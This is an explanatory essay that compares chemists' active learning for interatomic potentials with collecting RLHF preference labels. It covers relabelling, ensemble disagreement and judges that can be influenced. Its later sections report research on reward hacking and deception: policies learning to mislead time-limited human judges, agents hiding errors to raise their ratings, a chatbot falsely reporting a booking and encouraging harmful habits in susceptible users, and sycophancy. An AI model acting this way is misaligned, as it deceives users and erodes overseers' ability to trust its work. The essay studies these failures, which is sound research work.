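Active learning turned only MACE from unstable to stable. NequIP was already stable, and Allegro, which had the lowest force error, stayed unstable after almost three times as many new calculations as MACE. SchNet showed no measurable improvement. It uses only the distances between atoms, not directions, and Usman and colleagues suggest that this suits such a varied surface poorly. If so, more data may not be able to fix the problem.

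The test covered one nanocrystal at one temperature, and a larger labelling budget might have stabilised other designs. Still, a developer who buys more comparisons could have the same problem. If the reward model can't represent the difference between a sound argument and a merely plausible one, labelling more examples of both won't be enough.

### Collecting preferences as the policy changes

Online preference collection follows much the same steps. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the developer picks two and asks a person which is better. The developer then refits the reward model with the answer and continues training.

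*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that fresh labels help because the first reward model has seen mostly low-scoring responses and can become unreliable at the higher scores reached later in training. It also describes repeated labelling as expensive and time-consuming.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used repeated rounds of this kind in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In each round, they retrained the reward model on new human comparisons and restarted the policy from its original version.

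*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four such rounds, each using comparisons on 1,000 prompts judged by a 7-billion-parameter gold model. After the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at large distances, although some overoptimisation remained and most methods gained little after the third round.

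Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, partly because there were more of them. But training it on only the latest comparisons also prevented the collapse, with no more data than in the first round, so the source of the labels mattered as well as their number.

The starting policy also mattered, and restarting from the original one was the most reliable option. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, that policy didn't recover from earlier overoptimisation, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. A chemist can discard a ruined simulation and keep the improved potential, and a developer may likewise have to discard a policy and keep the improved reward model.

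### A formula for the benefit of relabelling

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of relabelling from their formula for reinforcement learning, R = d(a − b log d). Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round then adds (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)) to the gold score, and the total is

R = d(a − b log d + b log k)

Relabelling over k rounds therefore adds b·d·log k. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a single round reaches its peak of 1.36 at d = 2.72. Covering the same distance in four rounds would give 3.24.

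The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances, which are square roots of KL divergences, add up. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become too short. If it held for rounds of any length, the policy could climb to a new peak in every round, so k rounds would reach k times the height and improvement would be endless. The experiments of Wolf and colleagues don't test the estimate directly, because they restart the policy and so the distances don't add up.

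In Gao and colleagues' formula, collecting new labels closer to the current policy doesn't change the term with *a*. They connect this term with the random errors that make the gold score rise more slowly than the learned one, so relabelling doesn't reduce that loss. The formula also leaves out any mistakes the judge makes.

### How many labels uncertainty can save

The largest reported saving in labels comes from Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter policy and updated both it and the reward model after every 64 choices between two responses. For each prompt, the policy wrote sixteen responses, and the program selected for labelling the pair on which 100 small networks inside the reward model disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the policy did as well as one trained in the ordinary way on 200,000.

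This tenfold saving resembles the chemists' record, but part of it comes from the frequent updates. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million choices by extending fitted curves far beyond their data. A larger reward model trained on human feedback simulated all the choices in their data.

Other experiments suggest that the most uncertain pair isn't always the best one to label. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) selected pairs from the responses of 30 language models and had another language model judge them. Their best methods, which chose pairs likely to differ greatly in quality, beat a method that chose the most uncertain pair. These methods also matched or exceeded earlier ones with as little as a sixth of the labelled data. However, the responses didn't come from the policy in training, so this experiment can't show whether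 the labels would keep up with a changing policy.

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses uncertainty to decide which prompts need a judge. Each member of a committee of reward models votes for the best of 20 responses. If the votes are widely spread, the judge compares two of the responses. Otherwise, the committee supplies the label. The committee's labels train only the policy, because refitting the reward models on them would reinforce those models' mistakes. With the same number of judge labels, the method did better than three alternatives, though its lead over the strongest was small. The method relies on the committee not agreeing on a wrong answer.

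In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) found almost no benefit from active selection. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and tested policies of up to 7 billion parameters with several AI judges. Policies trained with active selection won no more comparisons than those trained with random selection, and each cycle of active selection took about 20 times as long. Active selection did help one small model avoid occasional collapses in its general abilities.

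Oh and colleagues suggest that responses from the current policy are already informative enough for random selection to work well. But they tried only one selection method, which favoured prompts with varied responses and then pairs with a large gap in implied reward. Their result doesn't contradict the saving Asghari and colleagues achieved with a different method.

None of these experiments collected new labels from people. They measured how many labels a method needs when the judge answers immediately and never tires, so they don't show whether people could supply those labels.

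### Cost, delay and information

For the cadmium selenide nanocrystal, one DFT step took about 20 seconds on eight graphics processors and gave an energy and 447 force components. At that speed, the 34 calculations that stabilised MACE would take about 11 minutes. All 1,034 calculations in its training data would take under six hours and provide more than 460,000 numbers.

Each comparison provides at most one bit, so 20,000 of them contain at most 2.5 kilobytes of information, about as much as a page of plain text. Labelling them at a minute each would take people about 333 hours. So little data is enough to train the reward model only because it has already learned a great deal about language in pretraining.

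Pausing training to get a human label for every uncertain response would be impractical. Suppose a run produces ten million responses and the reward model is unsure about 1% of them, or 100,000. If one annotator were always on duty and took a minute per label, the run would be paused for 69 days. Making 100,000 DFT calls at 20 seconds each would also be too slow. On-the-fly training works in chemistry because a potential for one material may need only a few dozen DFT calls.

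Labelling in batches removes much of the delay. With 64 annotators on call, the 20,000 choices in Asghari and colleagues' experiment would take 313 batches and a little over five hours. But if each comparison took an expert three hours, the wait would be 39 days and the work would total 60,000 hours, or about 30 years for one full-time expert.

Chemists can sometimes run a demanding calculation on small parts of a system instead of the whole. To study a defect in tungsten, Hodapp and Shapeev simulated thousands of atoms but ran DFT only on pieces of about 100 atoms, cut from the places where the potential was extrapolating. They needed only 20 to 40 training arrangements. This works because an atom's energy depends mainly on nearby atoms. A developer generally can't cut up a long report this way, because a conclusion on the last page may depend on an assumption on the first.

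### Hard comparisons and poor labels

The responses that most need labels are often the ones that people judge worst. A reward model may be unsure about a medical answer because its training data contained few like it, and an ordinary annotator may be unsure for much the same reason. Suppose either response is equally likely to be better, and an annotator picks the better one with probability q. The information in the verdict, in bits, is

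1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

If annotators agree on 80% of pairs, q is about 0.89 and each verdict provides 0.49 bits of information. If they agree on 60%, q is about 0.72 and each verdict provides 0.15 bits. On a technical question where q is 0.55, each verdict provides 0.007 bits, so a developer would need about 70 times as many verdicts as at 80% agreement to get the same information.

DFT has a milder form of this problem. Its usual versions are less accurate for some half-broken bonds, which are also rare in most training data. But chemists know about this weakness and can check such cases with a more suitable method.

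Researchers disagree about whether to label near-ties, pairs of responses that are almost equally good. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends labelling them as the most ambiguous and therefore the most informative pairs. The Bradley–Terry formula supports this, because the information a choice gives about the gap between two scores is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first response. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a tie and 0.045 for a gap of 3 points.

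Singhal and colleagues instead discard a pair if the predictions of the reward models in their committee are, on average, only a small distance from 50%. They keep a pair if half the models give one response a 95% chance of winning and the other half give it 5%, because a label could settle the disagreement. This seems sensible for human judges, whose choices between nearly equal responses may depend on which one they read first. But the filter identifies ties only from the reward models' predictions. If none of the models can detect a subtle error in one response, they may all rate the pair as even, and the filter would discard it before the judge sees it.

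Choosing the annotator as carefully as the question could help. Liu and colleagues describe methods that send comparisons to the people whose expertise should be most useful, and one method that selects conversations and annotators together. Matching annotators to questions raises q on specialist questions, but experts cost more and are harder to find at short notice.

Asghari and colleagues expect comparisons to become too difficult for people as AI responses grow more complex. They suggest that an AI system could explain why one response is better, so that a person only has to check the reasoning. This might make labels for difficult comparisons affordable, but each label would depend partly on the system that wrote the explanation.

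## Disagreement within a committee as a warning

Premise 7 assumes that disagreement within a committee shows where a model needs new labels. A committee usually has three to eight models, each of which starts from different random parameters or leaves out a different part of the data. Their disagreement about a case is the standard deviation of their predictions:

disagreement = √[ (1/n) Σ (prediction − average prediction)² ]

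Computing the disagreement among the committee's members takes no reference calculation, so a program can track it at every step of a simulation. For the same reason, the disagreement can't measure how far the committee as a whole is from the truth.

### Shared and individual error

The shared error is the gap between the committee's average prediction and the truth. Each member also has an individual error, the gap between its own prediction and that average. Averaged over the members, the squares add up exactly:

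mean squared error = (shared error)² + (disagreement)²

Suppose five reward models score a response 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and its true score is 0.5. The average is 2.0, so the shared error is 1.5, but the disagreement, measured as the standard deviation of the scores, is only 0.06. The disagreement would be the same if the true score were 2.0.

Averaging has a similar limit. If the individual errors are independent, averaging five models reduces them to about 45% of their usual size but leaves the shared error unchanged.

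### Water, ice and a hidden valley

Disagreement has nevertheless helped chemists build good potentials from little data. Schran, Brezina and Marsalek (2020), in *Committee neural network potentials control generalization errors and enable active learning*, trained several small networks on slightly different subsets of their data. They started with one simulation run with the reference method and selected the arrangements on which the networks disagreed most. They then used the committee to simulate water under new conditions, and ran the reference method only on the new arrangements with the most disagreement. After several rounds, 814 reference calculations were enough to describe liquid water at various temperatures and pressures, several forms of ice, and the surface between water and air.

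They also used disagreement to steer simulations. When the disagreement σ about the energy exceeds a threshold σ₀, the program adds ½k(σ − σ₀)² to the energy, where k sets the strength. This acts like a spring that pushes the atoms back towards arrangements on which the members agree. It is more selective than the KL penalty, since the atoms can move as far as they like as long as the members agree. But it doesn't keep the atoms out of a false well that every member has learned.

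Schwalbe-Koda, Tan and Gómez-Bombarelli (2021), in *Differentiable sampling of molecular geometries with uncertainty-based adversarial attacks*, did the opposite and searched for arrangements that divide a committee. Disagreement alone would be a poor target, because atoms pushed absurdly close together tend to produce plenty of it. They therefore maximised

exp(−E/kT) × (disagreement about the forces)²

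where E is the committee's average energy. The first factor favours arrangements that a real molecule might reach. A program can move the atoms directly uphill on this product, without running a simulation.

The first test of the method used an artificial landscape with two valleys and training data from only one. The first committee predicted a single valley, but its members disagreed about the region where the other lay, so the search explored that region. Displacing points at random instead collected more data, but its median error over more than 100 repetitions was two to three times as large as the search's. A developer could search in the same way for responses that are fairly probable under the starting policy and that several reward models score very differently.

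### Networks that go wrong together

Both methods work only if the members disagree where they are wrong. Kahle and Zipoli (2022), in *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, tested this by training eight networks on the energy of two argon-like atoms at ten distances between about 3.5 and 4.5 Å. The networks were very accurate within that range, but outside it they all departed from the true energy curve in much the same way.

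The direction of the error depended on the activation function, the curve each unit of a network applies to its input. At long distances, some activation functions made the predicted energy too low and others made it too high, so the error came partly from the members' shared design. When Kahle and Zipoli mixed activation functions within each network, the members differed more at long distances. At short distances, the members' predicted energy still changed too gently.

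They then tested committees of eight on realistic systems. For an aluminium surface hotter than any in the training data, and for high-energy arrangements of liquid water, the force errors were typically about ten times the disagreement among members. In water, the members sometimes agreed completely on a wrong force. For benzene, which used a different design of potential, errors and disagreement were about the same size. Choosing arrangements by committee disagreement would have been hardly better than choosing at random for aluminium, but somewhat better for water and benzene.

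Universal potentials can have the same problem. Beck, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models*, built a committee with little extra computation by giving one universal potential eight new output networks. These relied on the same internal description of each atom's surroundings but learned from different structures. Their disagreement about forces generally followed the true error, but it was occasionally low when the error was high. Beck and colleagues think this happened when a new structure resembled one in the training data, so that all eight networks gave similar answers. (They left the most extreme errors, about 0.02% of the main test data, out of the comparison.)

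In tests on potentials made for particular molecules, committees of fully independent networks gave only slightly better warnings than committees whose networks shared a description. Disagreement about energy was a weak guide to the true energy error for both kinds of committee. For ten organic molecules, the correlation between the two was only 0.37, even with independent networks.

Chepkasov and colleagues describe two recent comparisons with opposite results. Disagreement among six universal potentials tested on crystal defects had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the energy error and 0.70 with the force error. In tests on chemical reactions, another committee's disagreement correlated only weakly with the error, and the correlation changed from one round of active learning to the next. A signal based on how unfamiliar a structure is to a single pretrained potential worked better in those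 tests. Selecting structures with this signal reached a target error in 38% fewer rounds than random selection for energies and 28% fewer for forces.

These results can both be right, since they concern different potentials and different chemistry. Even a rank correlation of 0.88 doesn't show whether the disagreements are the right size. Dividing every disagreement by ten would leave the correlation unchanged, so a committee's disagreement can rank its errors almost correctly while underestimating all of them.

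### Turning disagreement into an error estimate

Chemists can correct this kind of overconfidence with some extra reference data. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Ho, Ortner and Wang, 2025) describes a general method called conformal prediction. Chemists run the reference calculation on a set of calibration cases, divide each error by the model's uncertainty estimate, and find the ratio that 90% of the cases stay below. For Kahle and Zipoli's aluminium surface that ratio is 14, so a disagreement of 10 meV/Å becomes an error limit of 140 meV/Å.

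For new cases from the same source, the true error then stays below the limit about 90% of the time. This guarantee no longer holds when the cases come from elsewhere, such as when a simulation reaches unfamiliar arrangements or training changes a policy. A single ratio is also crude if disagreement is more misleading in some surroundings than in others, so Ho and colleagues train a small network to choose the ratio for each atom from its surroundings. This still gives no warning when the committee members all make the same error, because their disagreement is zero and multiplying it by any ratio gives zero.

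Instead of a committee, PROBE uses a small classifier, trained to recognise a potential's unreliable predictions by examining the potential's internal representation. Chepkasov and colleagues report that it identified these predictions better than committee disagreement did. Because the classifier learns from cases whose true error is known, it can in principle detect errors that all members of a committee would share.

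Both corrections are harder to apply to reward models, because people supply choices rather than true scores. A developer can check whether people choose the first response in about 80% of the pairs for which the reward model predicts 80%, but they can't subtract a true score from a learned one.

A threshold that works for small systems may also fail for large ones. In *Does System Size Matter in Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials?*, Lortaraprasert, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2026) point out that programs often score an arrangement by the atom on which the committee disagrees most. That atom's disagreement is likely to be higher when there are more atoms, so a large ordinary crystal can score as high as a small one with a missing atom. A chemist who raises the threshold to accept the large crystal will then also accept the small defective one.

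The most disputed atoms in the large crystals had unusual surroundings and larger errors. Yet adding ordinary 500-atom crystals to the training data hardly reduced the disagreement about such crystals, while adding small crystals with missing atoms reduced the disagreement about defective crystals by roughly a hundred times as much. In this case, the committee's disagreement was a correct warning of errors but a poor guide to which structures to label.

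### Combining the scores of several reward models

During reinforcement learning, a committee of reward models (called an ensemble in the reward-modelling literature) has to give each response a single score. The simplest method is to take the mean of the models' scores. More cautious developers take the minimum, or subtract a penalty from the mean based on how widely the scores are spread. The table applies these methods to three invented responses.

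| Response | Scores from five reward models | True score | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.94 |
| Answer that one model overrates | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 4.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Answer that all five overrate | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.94 |

The mean ranks the answer that one model overrates above the sound one, while the minimum and the spread penalty rank them correctly. All three methods give the highest score to the answer that every model overrates. Cautious scoring can also undervalue good answers. If four models score an unusual but excellent proof 3 and the fifth scores it 0, its minimum is 0.

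The minimum and the spread make sense only if the members' scores have a common zero. The Bradley–Terry formula fixes only the gaps between scores, so one model's scores for a prompt could all be 5 points lower than the others'. That model would then supply every minimum, and the spread would be large even if all the members ranked the responses identically. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a small penalty during training that keeps the two scores in each comparison centred near zero. Schran and colleagues avoid a similar problem by selecting arrangements according to how much the members disagree about forces, which depend on the slope of the energy surface and so don't change when a constant is added to it.

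Even the plain mean can help when the members' errors differ. McKinney and colleagues used a small two-room simulated world where the policy earned reward for staying in the inner room. The training data rarely covered the outer room, and single reward models sometimes gave places there very high scores. New policies trained on a single model often did much worse than the original policy, and some earned almost nothing. Averaging five models lowered these false high scores, and every new policy did at least as well as the original.

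Coste and colleagues reported similar success with language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Using the ensemble's minimum score, or penalising the spread of its scores, almost eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling. With PPO, both methods reduced it, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. But the labels came from a gold model, so there was no human bias for the reward models to share.

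### Five pretraining runs

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and investigated how pretraining affects shared errors. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of training text. For each task, they fine-tuned every model five times, giving 25 reward models of each size.

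The largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out comparisons of summaries, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs usually gave their highest scores to different responses from the same set of 16. When one model scored a response highest, others from the same pretraining run tended to overrate it too, while models from other runs scored it much lower. A committee drawn from a single pretraining run therefore misses errors that a more varied committee would reveal.

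The more varied committees also produced better results. When a single reward model of the largest size chose the best of several summaries, its choice beat an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time. The rate was 87.3% with five models from one pretraining run and 90% with five from different runs. Averaging the scores usually worked about as well as any other way of combining them, and taking the minimum was generally worse.

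A still larger reward model was the judge in these comparisons. Its scores often fell during reinforcement learning when the policy trained on a single reward model or on a committee from one pretraining run. With committees from different runs, they fell only when the members were the smallest size. But a separate language model, which hadn't seen the preference data, detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model did. The larger model had learned from the same preference data as the committees, so it probably shared some of their mistakes.

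Even with the varied committees, the policy exploited preferences that all the members shared. In training for helpfulness, the share of the policy's answers containing lists rose to about half, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more of the original. When the goal was factual consistency, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers.

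Eisenstein and colleagues explain that committees often estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction, as the eight argon networks did. Combining the scores may even concentrate the policy on shared errors, because an answer that only one model overrates no longer wins, and the undeserved winners that remain are mostly answers that every model overrates.

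Few developers can afford to pretrain a language model five times, and most committees consist of the same pretrained model fine-tuned in different ways. In some recent methods, the members share even more. Asghari and colleagues (2026) chose comparisons using 100 small networks inside one reward model, so an error in the rest of that model might not make the networks disagree. AERO trains the policy on the committee's labels when the members agree, which passes their shared errors on to the policy.

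### Spot checks with DFT and with people

In both fields, committees miss errors that all their members share, so the analogy holds this far. It breaks down when someone checks a case on which the members agree.

A chemist can run DFT on a random sample of arrangements with low disagreement. If 1% of these arrangements have large errors, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. At 20 seconds per calculation, the check takes 100 minutes. It would probably miss a flaw that affects one arrangement in ten million, and it can't reveal errors in DFT itself. But DFT results don't depend on what the committee has learned, so the check exposes any error in the fit that the sample contains.

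People could judge 300 pairs of responses in about five hours, so time isn't the main obstacle. Whether their judgements expose an error that the reward models share depends on where the error came from. In Eisenstein and colleagues' data, lists were about equally common among the preferred and the rejected answers, so the labellers showed no general preference for lists. New labels on answers full of lists would probably correct the reward models. The preferred summaries, however, were slightly longer than the rejected ones. If people like longer summaries even when the extra length adds nothing, new labels will partly repeat the error.

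The reward models may have correctly rated the summaries without numbers as consistent, because a summary that makes fewer claims has fewer to get wrong. In that case the developers asked for the wrong thing, and a check against the same question wouldn't reveal the mistake.

A spot check cannot detect a bias that the reward models have learned from the labellers. In the earlier example, 70% of judges choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one. Given enough data, every member of the committee predicts 70%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.85 points in favour of the wrong answer, and their disagreement approaches zero. If a developer collects 300 new labels on such pairs, about 210 will favour the wrong answer, as the committee predicted, so the check will find no error in the reward models.

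High disagreement can also mislead. Kahle and Zipoli distinguish uncertainty due to a lack of data from uncertainty due to noise in the labels. For a learned potential, the cause is usually a lack of data, and one DFT calculation determines the energy of a disputed arrangement. But when people are evenly divided over a pair of responses, a reward model that has learned from 100 labels on such pairs may predict from about 40% to 60% support for the first response, depending on who happened to answer. Committee members trained on different samples of labels will then disagree, and the loop will request more labels. Reducing the standard deviation of the predicted support from 5 percentage points to 1 takes 2,500 labels, and the developer then knows what share of people prefer each response but not which response is better.

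Asking several people about the same pair would help separate the two causes. If they mostly agree, the committee probably lacked data, and if they don't, opinion is probably divided.

Developers could also train each member on labels from a different group, such as crowd workers or specialists, much as Kahle and Zipoli mixed activation functions to make their networks err differently. The members would then be less likely to share one group's bias, and their disagreement could expose a confident wrong answer that only the specialists recognise as wrong. It would also flag questions where the groups just want different things.

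## Judges who can be influenced by what they judge

Premise 8 of the argument from analogy is that the reference does not react to what it judges. This is plainly true of DFT, which gives a structure the same energy whether a chemist drew it or a search found it, and whichever learned potential proposed it. A structure that ranks high because of an error in the potential has no advantage under DFT, so one more calculation exposes the error.

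A human judge reads text from a policy that training has pushed towards whatever wins approval. If a response won approval for a bad reason, a second judge who reads it may approve it for the same reason.

### Score, verdict and quality

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three quantities: the score used in training, the verdict of a human judge with limited time, and actual quality, such as whether a program is correct. If all three are on one scale, then

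score − quality = (score − verdict) + (verdict − quality)

The fitting gap is the difference between the reward model's score and the judge's verdict, and the judging gap is the difference between that verdict and quality. When developers collect new labels, they ask for the verdict again. They can then compare it with the score and refit the model, which shrinks the fitting gap. The comparison gives no information about the judging gap because it doesn't measure quality.

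Suppose judges mark answers to technical questions out of 10. The policy starts with plain answers that deserve and get a 6. The reward model overrates length, so training first produces long answers. New labels correct that mistake, but the judges like statistics, so the reward model also learns to reward statistics and the policy starts inventing them. The numbers in the table are hypothetical.

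| Stage | Typical answer | Score | Verdict | Quality | Fitting gap | Judging gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Plain | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 1 | Long | 8.5 | 7 | 5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Round 2 | Confident, with invented statistics | 9.5 | 9 | 2 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Round 3 | As in round 2, after another refit | 9 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

By round 3, the reward model predicts the judges perfectly, and the answers are much worse than before training. If the judges are the reference, this doesn't count as overoptimisation, because their approval never fell. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process in which policies and evaluators adapt to each other and often end up with shared blind spots.

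DFT can also misjudge structures, and a search can exploit its errors. The search for Na₂CN₂ structures found a false favourite because PBE itself ranked it too low in energy. A judge with a fixed bias is therefore somewhat like DFT. But PBE's error there was on the scale of meV per atom, and calculations with other versions of DFT revealed it, whereas a persuasive text may move a verdict from one end of the scale to the other. Judges may also see only part of what happened, or a conversation may change what they want.

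### Errors that are too hard to check

Some responses contain mistakes that an honest, careful judge won't find in the time available. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes such mistakes more common. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers could see the passage and had three minutes per question to decide which of two answers was right. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The judges earned more money for correct verdicts.

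| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model made for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% before training, 65.1% after |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programs, two simple tests as the reward | 14.3 | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three settings. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Wrong programs from the trained model were harder to read and could pass every test a student wrote, while those from the original model typically failed the first test. Models trained directly on correctness misled the judges far less often.

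Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that, on the question-answering task, the reward model never saw the passage and the policy saw an extract too short to answer 86 to 88% of the questions. Training could therefore reward only convincing arguments, not correct answers.

They reran the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage and switching to a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer language model without giving both models the full passage, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the score rose.

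The original researchers reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique. They argue that many companies still have to shorten their inputs, and that people with little time can't check long sources either. This fairly describes some human judges, but the experiment still isn't a test of RLHF in general.

The human study still shows that people accept more wrong answers from a policy whose training reward ignored correctness, but it is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether their better-informed policy would also have made its remaining errors more convincing. The programming result may be sounder, although the code cut off roughly a third of those prompts too.

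### Flattery and style

Flattery can win approval even when the judge could easily check the answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people tend to prefer responses that match the user's views. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic responses about 9% higher. They also trusted the sycophantic model's competence and integrity more, which could make them less inclined to check its later answers.

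Training can turn a mild preference for agreement into a strong habit. Suppose people choose an agreeing response over a disagreeing one 55% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.2 points in the Bradley–Terry formula. If the starting policy agrees with users 30% of the time and τ is 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreement by e², about 7.4. It then agrees 76% of the time. (This assumes that the responses differ in score only through agreement.)

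It is harder to show that this happens in practice. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that the earlier evidence is mostly observational and often can't separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the training algorithm.

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-known case from a real product. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a reward based on users' ratings was only one of several changes that each looked beneficial but may together have made the model sycophantic.

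The trial before the launch, in which users liked the new version, was in effect a round of new labels. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, and some expert testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' reaction and later said this was "the wrong call". The trial failed as an extra check because much the same people answered much the same question as in the ratings. But OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment, and it didn't report an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

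### What the judge cannot see

A DFT calculation uses every atom's position, while a person judging an AI agent may see only a log or a final message. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what RLHF rewards in that situation. In one example, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages. If the log is empty, the judge can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure.

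Hiding errors can raise an agent's rating while making its work worse. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a visible failure −2, a hidden failure −5 and skipping the task 0, and the installation works half the time. If the agent leaves errors visible, its average value is 2, and the judge rates it at 2. If it hides them, a failed installation leaves an empty log. Suppose the judge thinks an empty log has a 10% chance of meaning a hidden failure and otherwise means the task was skipped. The judge then values the empty log at −0.5, so the agent's average rating rises to 2.75 while its true value falls to 0.5. Hiding errors lowers the rating only if the judge puts the chance of a hidden failure above 40%.

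Too much suspicion causes a different problem. If the judge assumes that a silent log means the agent skipped the work, the agent does better by printing long reports that nobody wants. Lang and colleagues call the first fault deceptive inflation and the excessive reporting overjustification. They prove that when RLHF's favoured policy differs from the truly best one, it must show at least one of these faults. (The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the judge.)

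More labels don't necessarily help, even if the developer knows exactly what the judge believes after seeing each log. The log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Comparisons therefore reveal only an average of the two cases, weighted by the judge's beliefs, so a reward function that favours suppressing errors can fit every comparison. In four small tests, modelling the judge's limited view led to the best policy three times and ordinary RLHF never did, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck.

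Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to earn poor ratings. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

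In another task, simulated users asked for advice about harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise these users from hints about their character and encouraged only them. If it gave them the worst possible answers and everyone else the same answers as before, average quality would fall by at most 2% of the scale. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no clear deterioration.

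Because the researchers used language models as the users and chose their weaknesses, the experiment can't measure how common such users are. It does show that a model can learn during training to find a small group of them, even if nobody intends it.

### Changing what the judge wants

A conversation may also change the judge's preferences in ways that outlast the verdict. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe in them. Showing him the first one earns −100 but makes him a believer, so each later one earns 100. Over ten steps the total is 800, compared with 0 for showing him none, so a system that maximises the total of Bob's ratings, each made by his preferences at the time, will convert him.

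Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but if he already believes in conspiracy theories, it would reward the system for keeping him believing them. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose preferences count and found that each either risks encouraging unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

In this case, the judging gap is hard to define because Bob's idea of quality is different before and after he is influenced. Chemists don't have this problem even when DFT gives two energies for the same arrangement of atoms, because the lower energy is better by definition.

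The best evidence on how much AI-written text can change people's views comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026). Across four experiments, 6,923 people held text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. On British policy questions, elite debaters who had prepared in advance shifted people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human message lengths and writing speeds, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

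Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and the share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the other party had made things up.

Most of the effect was temporary. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This suggests that one conversation rarely changes an opinion permanently, though the experiment doesn't cover people who talk to a chatbot every day. For labelling, the immediate effect matters more, because annotators usually give their verdict straight after reading. The AI systems were told to persuade people about politics, so the results are evidence that they can persuade, but not that RLHF teaches them to.

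### Which remedies restore independence?

A verdict is independent of the policy if the policy can change it only by changing the quality of the work. Some remedies achieve this for certain questions. Others help by making the judge harder to mislead, but a more persuasive policy can still mislead it.

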